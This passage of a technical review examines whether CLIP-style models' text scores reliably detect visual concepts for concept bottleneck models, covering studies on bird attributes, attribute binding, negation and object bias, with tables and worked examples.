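| Classifier trained on true labels | – | 98.0 | – | 99.9 |

On CUB, the gap for CLIP is 90 points. On MIT-States, using true labels more than doubled CLIP's result, so the classifier for that dataset had evidently learned many correct associations. Its task was easier, because each MIT-States class has only two concepts, compared with dozens for each bird species in CUB.

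Yun and colleagues also checked whether the classifier's largest weights belonged to the right concepts. On CUB, 37.6% did when the classifier was trained on CLIP's scores, compared with 96.5% when it was trained on true labels. On MIT-States, the largest weights belonged to the right object 68.5% of the time but to the right state only 34.3% of the time.

Some of the large fall to 8.0% may come from a difference in scale between CLIP's scores and the true labels. Suppose CLIP detects concepts perfectly, always scoring a present concept 0.26 and an absent one 0.24, and only one species has both a striped belly and a reddish-brown cap. A linear classifier can recognise that species by adding the two scores, multiplying by 100 and subtracting 51. A bird with both features gets 1, and a bird with only one gets −1. If the scores are replaced with true labels of 1 and 0, the same classifier gives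 the bird with one feature 100 − 51 = 49 and mistakes it for the species with both. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes well-calibrated scores.

In a milder version of the test, they replaced CLIP's score with a 1 for each attribute the species has and left the other scores unchanged. Accuracy on CUB recovered to 32.9%. They conclude that the classifier relies on scores for attributes the bird does not have. That may be right, but this version also keeps most of the inputs in the range the classifier was trained on, so the result doesn't show whether the cause is reliance on the wrong concepts or the problem of scale.

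Their last experiment, on MIT-States, is harder to explain away. When they replaced the text embeddings with the same number of random directions, combined accuracy fell only from 20.4% to 19.3%, compared with 20.9% for the full image embedding. Nearly all of the accuracy therefore came from the image encoder, and the concept names added about one percentage point. This agrees with the random-word experiments on concept bottleneck models.

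Zang, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts*, concluded that CLIP does learn concepts, but that earlier tests measured them poorly. Some tests used experts' phrases such as "crested head pattern", which are unlike ordinary captions, so CLIP may fail because of the wording. Others credited CLIP with recognising concepts when it was recognising the class name. On CUB, accuracy was 63.1% with the species name alone, 63.5% with the name and a language model's descriptions, 62.1% with the name and randomly shuffled descriptions, and 5.3% with the descriptions alone.

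To find better phrases, the team took objects from the captions of three million web images and asked GPT-3 for visual features of each object. They kept phrases with high mutual information, across the captioned images, between CLIP's score for the phrase and whether GPT-3 labeled it relevant to the object in the caption. "White belly" did well, and "fish-eating" did badly because CLIP's scores for it did not match GPT-3's labels. As Zang and colleagues note, mutual information is also high when two quantities disagree systematically, so a phrase could in principle pass even if CLIP consistently gave it low scores on images where it applies. For each dataset, the team then chose a short list of phrases, preferring those that apply to many classes.

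Their results on CUB compare this selection with phrases picked at random from GPT-3's suggestions:

| | Random selection | Selection with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Class accuracy | 68.5% | 83.4% |
| Class accuracy with "true" concepts put in | 3.6% | 44.6% |
| Precision, judged by people | 24.2% | 67.3% |
| Thoroughness, judged by people | 27.0% | 71.0% |

GPT-3 generated the "true" concepts in the second row by labeling whether each class of bird usually has the attribute. That row therefore measures agreement with GPT-3's labels for the class, which could be wrong for a particular photograph.

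Precision is a closer measure of concept presence. Paid workers looked at 100 correctly classified photographs and judged whether the five concepts that contributed most to each prediction described the picture. About a third did not, even after a selection designed to keep the concepts CLIP handles best. This result may still somewhat overstate CLIP's accuracy, because the workers saw no misclassified photographs and a phrase like "black eyes" counts as correct on most birds whether or not CLIP responded to the eyes. The judgements were also noisy, with pairs of workers agreeing 69.4% of the time across the datasets.

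Much of the conflict between the two studies comes from differences in definition. Yun and colleagues asked whether CLIP recognises the attributes that bird experts had listed, while Zang and colleagues asked whether one can find a list of properties that CLIP recognises. Such a list can easily exist even if CLIP doesn't recognise the experts' attributes. Zang and colleagues' result is therefore somewhat encouraging for a designer who is free to choose the vocabulary, but not for one who needs "striped belly" because ornithologists use it, since their selection method would drop the phrase if CLIP scored it badly.

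The studies also differ in ways unrelated to definitions. Zang and colleagues used a larger version of CLIP and standardised the scores before training the classifier, which should reduce the scale problem. Yet with randomly selected phrases, substituting the "true" concepts still gave only 3.6%. Scale alone is therefore unlikely to explain the earlier study's poor result, although the two studies took their ground truth from different sources.

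The later team also found that CLIP's scores weren't good enough to use unchanged, so they fine-tuned its last projection layers, using CLIP's own class predictions as labels and GPT-3's table of which classes have which concepts. Precision rose by 7.9 points on bird species left out of the fine-tuning, and by 10.3 points on birds when they fine-tuned on ImageNet.

### A repair with a few labels, and an unclear measure

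Apart from the workers' judgements, both studies took their "true" concepts from each image's class. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) compares CLIP's scores with the attribute labels of CUB, RIVAL10 and AwA2, and tests a way to improve the agreement. The experiments use an OpenCLIP model, so they extend the evidence beyond OpenAI's original CLIP. Values are percentages.

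| | Class accuracy, CLIP | Class accuracy, repaired | Concept accuracy, CLIP | Concept accuracy, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 75.84 | 81.45 | 24.43 | 63.53 |
| RIVAL10 | 95.63 | 98.47 | 58.85 | 77.48 |
| AwA2 | 90.14 | 93.20 | 49.02 | 81.13 |

The researchers report a concept accuracy of 24.43% on CUB but give no formula for it. Whether that is worse than guessing depends on how they calculated it. CUB's 312 attributes fall into 28 groups, such as throat colour and wing shape. If a typical bird has one value from each group, 28 of the 312 attributes are present, or 9%, and answering "absent" every time would be right 91% of the time. The reported figure therefore cannot be ordinary accuracy with a sensible threshold.

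For a photograph with n attributes truly present, the researchers may have taken the n highest-scoring attributes and calculated the share that were correct. Choosing at random would give about 9%, so 24% would show a weak but real ability. This fits their description of the result as "low yet non-trivial".

Alternatively, they may have used ordinary accuracy with far too low a threshold. Text scores are nearly always positive, so a threshold of zero would mark almost everything as present and again be right about 9% of the time. A low accuracy would then be due more to the threshold than to CLIP. Either way, 75.84% and 24.43% can't be compared directly, because guessing among 200 species and guessing among attributes have different success rates. For the same reason, the 24% shouldn't be compared with the 97% that Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks achieved on CUB, which was ordinary accuracy.

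Comparing the scores before and after the repair is safer, provided the measure stayed the same. The repair keeps CLIP frozen and adds a learned correction to each text score:

$$s = x\cdot y + \mathrm{LN}(\bar p)\cdot w$$

The first term is the usual text score. In the second, $\bar p$ is the average of the patch tokens, the vectors that the image encoder keeps for the small squares of the picture. LN brings their numbers to a standard scale, and $w$ is a weight vector learned for that concept. Three losses train the correction:

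- a concept loss, which pulls the scores towards human labels on the few photographs that have them;
- a contrastive loss, which makes the scores of two images of the same class similar and separates them from those of other classes;
- a class loss, which trains the final classifier.

For the results in the table, the team used labels for nine photographs per species on CUB, eight per class on RIVAL10 and ten per class on AwA2. For RIVAL10, this meant labelling 80 photographs for 18 attributes each, or 1,440 yes-or-no judgements. CUB still required a lot of annotation, with 1,800 photographs and 312 attributes each, or more than 560,000 judgements.

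The contrastive loss spreads the labels to the unlabelled photographs, but it can also blur differences between photographs of the same species. If one shows a sparrow's striped belly and another shows the same species from behind, the loss pushes their scores for "striped belly" together. The repaired model can therefore improve by learning which attributes each class usually has. Such a model would score perfectly on AwA2, where every image of a class has the same labels, so the 32-point gain there is weak evidence that the repaired model detects what is visible. RIVAL10 is a better test because people labelled each image separately, and the gain there was the smallest, at about 19 points.

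A medical experiment used PLIP, a CLIP-like model for pathology, to predict 31 attributes of the appearance of white blood cells, without predicting classes. Training on half of the attribute labels raised accuracy from 42.56% to 64.19%. An ordinary attribute predictor built on the same image encoder reached 66.11%, so the text scores gave no advantage with that many labels, though they helped when labels were scarcer.

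The researchers also trained an ordinary ResNet-18 to reproduce the concept scores, much as Label-free CBM does. Its concept accuracy on CUB was 18.84% when trained on CLIP's scores and 63.17% when trained on the repaired model's. Training a separate network on CLIP's scores evidently does not remove their errors.

### Trained bottlenecks against expert labels

Debole and colleagues compared LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM with a bottleneck trained on human labels. They gave every method the dataset's own list of concepts, so that each score could be checked against human labels and no method could benefit from thousands of extra phrases. They also added a simple method that trains a bottleneck on yes-or-no answers from LLaVA-Phi3, a small language model that accepts images.

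The tasks differ a good deal in difficulty. On Shapes3d, a set of computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts, the model decides whether a scene contains a red pill-shaped object. On CelebA, it predicts the gender label from the other 39 attributes. On CUB, it picks one of 200 bird species from 112 attributes.

Apart from AUC and leakage, the comparison includes *disentanglement*, which asks whether each score carries information about one concept only. Debole and colleagues train a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict the human labels from the model's scores. They then record how much the forest uses score $i$ for concept $j$. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of score $i$'s total use that goes to concept $j$, its disentanglement is

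$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij}\,\log_k P_{ij}$$

where $k$ is the number of concepts. A score that helps to predict only "striped belly" gets 1. A score that helps equally with every concept gets 0. The scale is lenient in between: with 112 concepts, a score that serves "striped belly" and "brown wing" equally still gets 0.85.

| Dataset and method | Class F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage | Disentanglement |
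|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shapes3d** | | | | |
| Human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| LLaVA labels | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| **CelebA** | | | | |
| Human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| LLaVA labels | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
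| Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| **CUB** | | | | |
| Human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| LLaVA labels | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

A model's class performance is a poor guide to how well its concept scores match human labels. On CelebA, LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM all predict the class slightly better than the bottleneck trained on human labels, but their concept scores match those labels much less well. On CUB, LaBo and Label-free CBM have the same concept AUC, but their class F1 scores are 0.27 and 0.68 respectively. Debole and colleagues attribute LaBo's low class F1 to its image network, the only one in the CUB comparison not already trained on CUB. VLG-CBM's concept scores on CUB match human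 labels far better than Label-free CBM's, but its class F1 is lower.

The AUC values need caution because many are far below 0.5, the average expected from a score unrelated to its concept. An AUC of 0.25 would mean that images without the concept outscore images with it three times out of four, so reversing the scores would produce a fairly good detector. Such a result is hard to explain as an average over 112 attributes, and the main text offers no explanation. The values would make more sense as areas under a precision–recall curve, where an uninformative score gets roughly the share of images that contain the concept, but the paper describes them as areas under the ROC curve. The order of the methods may still be informative, but it is not safe to conclude from these values that a given score is worse than chance.

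Debole and colleagues conclude that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated. Their table supports this for leakage, which has a correlation of only about −0.15 with concept AUC across the fifteen rows. On CelebA, the bottleneck trained on LLaVA's answers has the best AUC of the four machine-labelled methods but almost the maximum leakage. Even with human labels, leakage on CelebA is 0.41, and "big lips" and "bald" apparently contribute most.

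Disentanglement, by contrast, correlates strongly with concept AUC, at about 0.97 over the same rows, and Debole and colleagues note that the two rise together. A fourth measure, of whether the scores are more entangled than the human labels, also improves with AUC. Concept AUC therefore correlates only weakly with leakage, and its correlation with class F1 is also weak, at about 0.30. These correlations pool three very different datasets, so they are only a rough summary.

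LaBo's leakage on CUB is low because its scores carry very little information about the species, so the low leakage isn't evidence of good concepts either.

### Detectors and language models as annotators

Some of these errors come from the labels the models learned from. Debole and colleagues compared each source of automatic labels with the human labels, and the table gives the average precision and recall, in that order.

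| | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

No annotator is best on every dataset. Grounding DINO, the detector VLG-CBM uses, matches the human labels closely on birds but poorly on faces. LLaVA-Phi3 does better than CLIP on birds and faces but worse on computer-generated scenes, even though the concepts there are simple colours and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that these scenes are too unlike the images in the models' training data.

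In each dataset, the machine-labelled bottleneck with the highest concept AUC was the one trained on labels from the most precise annotator, which was CLIP on Shapes3d, LLaVA on CelebA and Grounding DINO on CUB. But high precision did not guarantee a high AUC. LLaVA's labels on CUB had a precision of 0.92, yet the bottleneck trained on them had a concept AUC of only 0.43, compared with 0.91 for human labels. Missed attributes may partly explain this, since LLaVA's recall of 0.66 means that it marked about a third of the true attributes as absent in the training data.

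Asking a language model about each concept separately also takes a lot of computation. CUB's 4,800 training photographs and 112 attributes require nearly 540,000 questions. Debole and colleagues chose LLaVA-Phi3 as a compromise between quality and computation, and they expect larger models to label better. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the table is a poor guide to how well the best current ones could label concepts.

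Newer CLIP-style encoders are also missing from most of this evidence. Yun et al., Zang et al. and Debole et al. all used OpenAI's CLIP for their text scores, and the repair experiments used OpenCLIP. None of the four main comparisons includes SigLIP or SigLIP 2, whose different training loss might affect how scores for separate concepts behave.

### The same class with and without the part

Labels that describe a whole species can't be used to test whether a score responds to what is visible in a photograph. A direct test requires photographs of the same class, some that show a given part and some that don't. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak et al., 2025) compares CLIP's scores for the part between these two groups.

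CLIP often failed to give the higher score to the photograph that showed the part, and its results were close to chance. Such scores can still help a classifier if they are higher for one class as a whole than for others, but they don't show whether the part is in a particular picture.

If the photographs are paired at random, the failure rate is one minus the AUC, so guessing gives 0.5 for both.

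Wrong labels could be to blame for some of the failures, since human annotators make mistakes. Let $A$ be the AUC that CLIP would get with perfect labels. Let $e$ be the share of "present" photographs that really lack the part and $f$ the share of "absent" photographs that really show it. If the mistakes are unrelated to CLIP's scores, the measured AUC is

$$A_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - e - f)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

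Suppose CLIP had a true AUC of 0.9, and one label in five were wrong both among images labeled as having the concept and among those labeled as lacking it. The measured AUC would be 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.74, a failure rate of 0.26. For the failure rate to reach 0.40, which is still better than guessing, the two error rates, $e$ and $f$, would have to add up to 0.75. At a sum of 1, the labels contain no information. That much label noise is hard to believe, but less noise could still hide a weak ability to detect the concept. With the same one-in-five errors, a true AUC of 0.67 would also give a failure rate of 0.40.

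The small size of some parts is a more plausible explanation for the score's failures, because CLIP compresses the whole photograph into one embedding and a bird's bill or foot fills only a tiny fraction of the frame. Even so, this would not make the score a more trustworthy measure of presence. The available evidence on size is also mixed. For colour attributes on CUB, Yun and colleagues found no strong relation between the size of a body part and how often the classifier gave its largest weights to the right attributes. It got the colour of the nape right 56.4% of the time and the colour of the wing, a much larger part, 41.7% of the time. But those weights describe species, so they are weak evidence of whether CLIP detects a part in a single photograph.

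Photographs with and without a part can also differ in other ways. A picture that hides the tail may be a close-up of the head, which makes the species easier to recognise. That could raise the scores for every concept associated with that species, including its tail, which would cancel a real response to the tail. Kazmierczak and colleagues therefore propose a correction, CHILI, that uses evidence from inside the image encoder instead of relying on the final embedding.

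Generated images allow tighter control than photographs. For *SUB* (2025), Bader, Girrbach and colleagues generated 38,400 images based on 33 of CUB's species, replacing one attribute in each, such as wing colour or belly pattern, with one the species does not normally have. A model that infers attributes from the species will tend to give the usual attribute a high score instead of detecting the one shown. Concept bottleneck models did not reliably identify the substituted attributes. Some of the errors may come from the unusual combinations and artificial images. Even so, a user who wants to know whether a particular bird has a striped belly needs a score that is accurate even when the bird differs from the rest of its species.

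## Why an image can score high for a concept it does not contain

A bird with a plain belly can get a high score for "striped belly" if its wings are striped, or if the picture contains other things that captions tend to mention along with striped bellies. Adding "no" to a phrase also barely changes its score. All three errors come from how CLIP learns from captions.

### Concepts that appear together

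CLIP's loss rewards any cue that helps match an image with its caption. Captions that mention a tail usually accompany pictures of animals, so a text embedding for "tail" that points partly towards "cat" helps find the right picture. As a result, a photograph of a cat's face can score high for "tail" with no tail in view.

Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, tested how far such associations can mislead CLIP. They placed pictures of two different fruits or vegetables, such as a lemon and an eggplant, side by side and had CLIP complete the sentence "In this picture, the color of the lemon is" with one of five colours. CLIP was almost always right when shown a single object. With two, it chose the other object's colour about 80% of the time, so its accuracy fell below the 20% expected from guessing.

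Their explanation is that CLIP treats both the image and the sentence as unordered collections of concepts. "Lemon" already implies yellow, so for an image of a lemon and an eggplant, "yellow lemon" describes only the lemon, while "purple lemon" matches something in both objects. A two-dimensional example reproduces this. Suppose "lemon" and "yellow" both have the vector (1, 0), "eggplant" and "purple" both have (0, 1), and the embedding of an image or phrase points along the sum of its concepts. The image points along (1, 1). "Yellow lemon" points along (1, 0) and has a cosine of 0.71 with the image, while "purple lemon" points along (1, 1) and has a cosine of 1.

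The team then generated images of fruits and vegetables in unnatural colours, such as a red lemon next to a green eggplant. CLIP chose each of the two colours about equally often. The same arithmetic predicts a tie. If the directions for lemon, red, eggplant and green are all at right angles to one another, "red lemon" and "green lemon" each match two of the image's four concepts, so both have a cosine of 0.71 with the image.

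The bias also affects how CLIP matches parts to objects. In a test with 356 computer-generated scenes, CLIP had to choose which of eight parts an object has, such as a tail for a cat or a wheel for a car. It again tended to pick a part of the other object. Yamada and colleagues also inspected 100 of CLIP's wrong answers to questions about colour in ordinary photographs and attributed roughly half to this bias.

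These tests make CLIP choose between concepts, most of which appear in the image. They therefore show that a second object can raise the score of a wrong description, but they don't measure how much a typical background raises the score of a part that isn't visible.

The bias was weaker in models that learn by writing captions. OFA, which learns only by predicting text one piece at a time, showed almost none. BLIP-2 also trains with a contrastive loss, and its caption-writing part still gave the other object's colour 48% of the time. Contrastive training is a likely cause, although these models differ in other ways.

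### Which attribute belongs to which object

Binding means recording which attribute belongs to which object. An embedding that only adds up its concepts cannot do this, since the order of addition makes no difference:

$$\underbrace{(v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{cube}}) + (v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{ball}})}_{\text{red cube, blue ball}} = \underbrace{(v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{cube}}) + (v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{ball}})}_{\text{blue cube, red ball}}$$

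The two scenes have the same embedding, so they get the same score for every phrase. By the same reasoning, a bird with a red head and black wings would score as high for "red wing" as a bird with a black head and red wings.

Researchers usually test binding by giving CLIP a correct caption and a version with the attributes swapped. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built one such benchmark, ARO, from real photographs. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) reports that CLIP chooses the correct caption 63% of the time in ARO's attribute test, compared with 50% for guessing. Lewis and colleagues used rendered shapes instead. Kang, Song and colleagues (*Is CLIP ideal?*, 2025) measured 20–22% accuracy for two CLIP models on that test, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

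A model may fail to match images with captions for either of two reasons. The embeddings may not record which attribute belongs to which object, or the image and text embeddings may each record it in a way that their dot product does not reflect. To distinguish these possibilities, Koishigarina and colleagues trained two linear probes for each kind of object, such as a cube. One predicted the object's colour from image embeddings, and the other predicted it from text embeddings. The test scenes combined colours and objects in pairs that the probes had not seen in training. These scenes came from CLEVR, which contains simple shapes, and PUG:SPARE, which contains animals whose attributes do not depend on their position.

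| | CLEVR | PUG:SPARE |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, choosing between correct and swapped captions | 58% | 50% |
| Probe on image embeddings | 96% | 95% |
| Probe on text embeddings | 100% | 100% |
| CLIP with a learned linear correction, choosing between captions | 95% | 94% |

Koishigarina and colleagues compare the probes with random guessing among eight attributes, which gives about 12%. This baseline is too easy to beat, because if an embedding recorded only which two colours were present, and not which object had which, a probe could guess between them and be right half the time. Their control is a better comparison. It is a pair of encoders trained to recognise attributes without linking them to objects, and probes on these reached 66% for images and 85% for text. The evidence for binding is therefore clearer in CLIP's image embeddings, where probes reached 96%, than in its text embeddings.

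A second experiment supports the result for images. Each scene contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half of the scenes also contained one red sphere. That sphere's colour and shape each appeared elsewhere in the scene, so only their combination was unusual. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time in scenes of up to 35 objects, while scoring the images against captions did no better than chance.

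Comparing the image and text embeddings evidently loses information that the image embedding contains. Suppose two captions differ only in which object is red and which is blue, and the concepts they share give both a score of 0.24. The image embedding also has a component along one axis that is +0.1 if the cube is red and −0.1 if it is blue. The text embedding has a similar component along a perpendicular axis, so the two components add nothing to the dot product and both captions still score 0.24. If a matrix rotates the text's axis onto the image's, the correct caption scores 0.25 and the one with the colors swapped scores 0.23.

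Koishigarina and colleagues learned such a matrix $A$ and replaced the text score $x\cdot y$ with $x\cdot Ay$, leaving both encoders unchanged. They trained the matrix on captions and their swapped versions; the last row of the table shows the results. On CLEVR, the cosine between the image probes' weights and the text probes' weights rose from 0.20 to 0.75, as expected if the matrix aligns how image and text embeddings encode binding.

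So an image can get a low or ambiguous score for "red wing" even when its embedding contains the relevant information. A direction learned from labelled photographs may separate red wings from red heads where the phrase does not. The rendered scenes probably exaggerate how well this works, though. On the attribute test in ARO, the matrix raised accuracy only from 63% to 69%, and it slightly reduced accuracy at classifying single objects. The accuracy of image probes also fell from about 90% in scenes with two objects to around 60% in scenes with many.

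### Why "no stripes" scores like "stripes"

Some concept lists include absences, such as "no stripes". CLIP's training does little to make the text encoder separate this phrase from "stripes", because captions rarely mention what a picture lacks. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites a figure of at most 0.7% of captions, and *Know "No" Better* (2025) reports that captions with a negation often do not match their images. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* that a training batch also seldom contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass". An encoder that ignores "not" can therefore still achieve a low loss.

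*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) measures the effect with NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples. In one task, the model must pick the correct description of an image from four options. On photographs from the VOC2007 dataset, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the correct description said that something was present, but only 3% when it said that something was absent.

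Random guessing would score 25%, so a score of 3% suggests a systematic error. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and no cat. The correct answer is "This image does not include a cat", and one wrong answer is "This image does not include a dog". If the encoder ignores "not", the wrong answer scores higher because the photograph shows a dog. A concept bottleneck model with "no stripes" on its list of concepts could make the same mistake and treat stripes as evidence that there are none.

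Larger CLIP models did no better on NegBench's multiple-choice questions, and neither did SigLIP or AIMV2, a more recent encoder. ConCLIP, a version of CLIP trained specifically on negation, does separate negated captions from positive ones, but it gives nearly all negated captions the same embedding, so "no dog" and "no cat" are hard to tell apart.

Alhamoud and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on web images whose captions a language model had rewritten to mention objects absent from the image. The first two columns of the table below show the percentage of searches that returned the right COCO image in the top five results.

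| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary searches | Searches with a negation | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Same images, original captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| Captions that mention absent objects | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| The same, plus multiple-choice training | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |

Training CLIP on captions that mention absent objects improved searches with a negation by 9.8 points, but training on the original captions alone improved them by 6.5 points. Most of the gain therefore came from further training on image-caption pairs rather than from learning negation. The multiple-choice results are better evidence that CLIP learned negation, because training on the original captions lowered its score on that test. However, training on questions of the same form as the test may have contributed to the highest score.

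Sammani and colleagues object to the search measure because it counts only one image as correct, although many COCO images may fit "a kitchen with no person". They instead had a multimodal language model judge the top result, first on whether the image matched the rest of the query and then on whether the excluded object was absent.

| Model | Rest of the query matches | Both conditions hold | Share of matches without the excluded object |
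|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 47.2% | 40.3% | 85% |
| ConCLIP | 47.2% | 41.6% | 88% |
| NegCLIP, trained on altered captions | 62.0% | 53.1% | 86% |
| CLIP fine-tuned by Alhamoud and colleagues | 49.9% | 43.8% | 88% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, hardly differs between models, so NegCLIP's large lead comes from matching the rest of the query better. CLIP's 85% also shows that a model can easily avoid the excluded object by chance, since most kitchens in COCO presumably contain no person.

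The text encoder registers negation at an intermediate stage. *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, 2024) traced this to particular parts of the encoder. Sammani and colleagues had a language model negate 4,000 captions and trained linear classifiers to tell the originals from the negated versions. At the fourth layer, the classifiers were at least 99% accurate in all three CLIP models tested. A classifier could achieve this by detecting words such as "no" and "without", so the result doesn't prove that the encoder connects the negation with the right object.

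They therefore also tested whether the direction has an effect. Let $h$ be the vector that summarises the text at a given layer and $w$ the classifier's direction, scaled to length one. They replaced $h$ with

$$(1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,w$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The location of this step matters. Adding a fixed vector $n$ to every final text embedding $y$ would add $x\cdot n$ to an image's score, whichever object the query excluded. Inside the encoder, later layers can still combine the change with the named object.

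On 900 short queries, the change raised the share of correct top results from 44.9% to 54.3%, about the same as the 53.1% reached by the model fine-tuned on millions of negated captions. Sammani and colleagues claim to surpass that model, but the fine-tuned model's top results scored slightly higher with two of their three judge models. Their method also requires knowing in advance that a query contains a negation. A designer who controls the concept list can more simply include only "stripes" and count stripes as absent when an image's score falls below a chosen threshold.

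### Captions leave out most of the picture

A photograph of a bird shows its belly, the light and the leaves behind it, while the caption may be just "a bird on a branch". In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) argue that this information imbalance causes both the modality gap and a bias towards objects over attributes.

The image encoder computes an embedding without access to the caption, so it does best by emphasising what captions usually mention, which is mostly objects. Suppose 100 photographs show birds with striped bellies, and 90 of the captions contain "bird" but only three mention stripes. Encoding the bird helps match 90 of these photographs to their captions, while encoding the stripes helps with only three. The word "striped" may be common in captions overall, such as those for shirts, but the benefit of encoding stripes here depends on how often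 captions mention them when they are visible.

The same uncertainty helps explain the gap between image and text embeddings. No encoder can predict which details a caption will include, so it can't place the image exactly where the caption will be. According to Schrodi and colleagues, the gap emerges as training balances keeping matching pairs close against spreading the embeddings out.

"Two Effects, One Trigger" tests whether an information imbalance, in which captions omit much of what images show, causes both the gap between image and text embeddings and CLIP's bias towards objects over attributes. The first experiments used images of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other attributes. A full caption listed every attribute, and shorter captions left some out while the images stayed the same. CLIP models were also trained on web images with altered captions.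 The paper concludes from these experiments that the imbalance is the main cause of both effects.

Object bias helps explain why a score for "striped belly" may depend mainly on whether the image contains a bird. But existing models with less object bias do not necessarily recognise attributes better, so reducing the bias may not be enough to make the scores reliable.

### An argument that no single vector can suffice

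Kang and colleagues argue that better data cannot fix these errors, because they follow from giving each image and each text a single vector of length one and comparing them by cosine. They imagine ideal encoders that can place any image or text wherever they like in the space. Their world is simplified to a limited number of distinct objects, attributes that any object can have, and spatial relations. The cosines should then meet four conditions:

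- **Content.** An image scores higher for an object it contains than for one it does not, and images of the same object are more similar than images of different objects.
- **Binding.** An image of a red cube and a blue ball has a different embedding from one with the colours swapped, and a red object scores higher for "red" than the same object in another colour.
- **Space.** Images with different arrangements have different embeddings, and images that share an arrangement are more similar than images that do not.
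- **Negation.** "Not chair" is less similar to "chair" than to other texts, and an image of a chair scores lower for "not chair" than for other texts. "Not chair" and "not penguin" are more similar than "chair" and "penguin", because many images fit both negations.

Kang and colleagues claim to prove that a space that meets the content condition cannot meet any of the other three. For binding, the proof first places an image of two objects as close as possible to both objects and far from all others, which makes its embedding the sum of the two objects' embeddings, scaled to length one. It then assumes that giving object $o$ the attribute $a$ moves its image embedding $i(o)$ towards the attribute's text embedding $t(a)$:

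$$i(o_a) = (1-\delta)\,i(o) + p\,t(a)$$

Here $\delta$ is small and $p$ keeps the length at one. A red cube plus a blue ball now gives the same total as a blue cube plus a red ball, as in the earlier sum.

The second step is the most doubtful, and Kang and colleagues call it a "strong assumption". The binding condition requires only that a red cube move somewhat towards "red". The proof allows no other movement except random noise, so red has to change every object in the same way. But a cube could also move in a direction specific to red cubes, and the two totals would then differ.

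The first step of the proof has a related weakness. The conditions require only that some cosines be larger than others, but the proof replaces them with one position that maximises a particular sum. With a finite number of concepts, the required inequalities hold with some margin, so one can move the embeddings of the two swapped scenes slightly apart without changing which cosines are larger. This satisfies the content and binding conditions together.

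The proof for negation goes wrong in a similar way. It places "not chair" exactly opposite "chair", which makes the two negated phrases as dissimilar as "chair" and "penguin". The conditions do not require exact opposites. Let the texts be "chair" (1, 0, 0), "penguin" (0, 1, 0), "not chair" (−0.6, 0, 0.8) and "not penguin" (0, −0.6, 0.8). Two images then score as follows:

| Image embedding | "chair" | "penguin" | "not chair" | "not penguin" |
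|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair (0.96, 0, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0 | −0.35 | 0.22 |
| Penguin (0, 0.96, 0.28) | 0 | 0.96 | 0.22 | −0.35 |

The cosine is 0.64 between "not chair" and "not penguin", 0 between "chair" and "penguin", and −0.6 between "chair" and "not chair". All the negation conditions hold, and each image scores highest for the object it shows.

The experiments on binding support the same conclusion. Kang and colleagues expect that re-projecting CLIP's embeddings cannot help, but Koishigarina and colleagues re-projected them with a matrix and reached 94–95% on swapped captions. A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend, namely that embeddings close to simple sums will confuse swapped scenes and that a vector of fixed size can hold only a limited number of bindings. This limit is consistent with the decline of the image probes in crowded scenes.

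### Harder negatives, newer encoders and richer captions

Kang and colleagues propose a remedy called dense cosine similarity maps, or DCSMs. A program computes the cosine between each word fragment of the text and each patch token of the image, instead of comparing two summary vectors. It replaces the rows for words such as "not" and "left of" with fixed random values that serve as markers. A small convolutional network then turns the resulting grid into one score.

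Kang and colleagues compared this method with several encoders. The table gives accuracy in percent. The fruit test uses the same pictures as Yamada and colleagues' first experiment, the shapes are from Lewis's test, and the photographs are from ARO.

| | Fruit colours | Coloured shapes | Attributes in photographs | Negation (NegBench, COCO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
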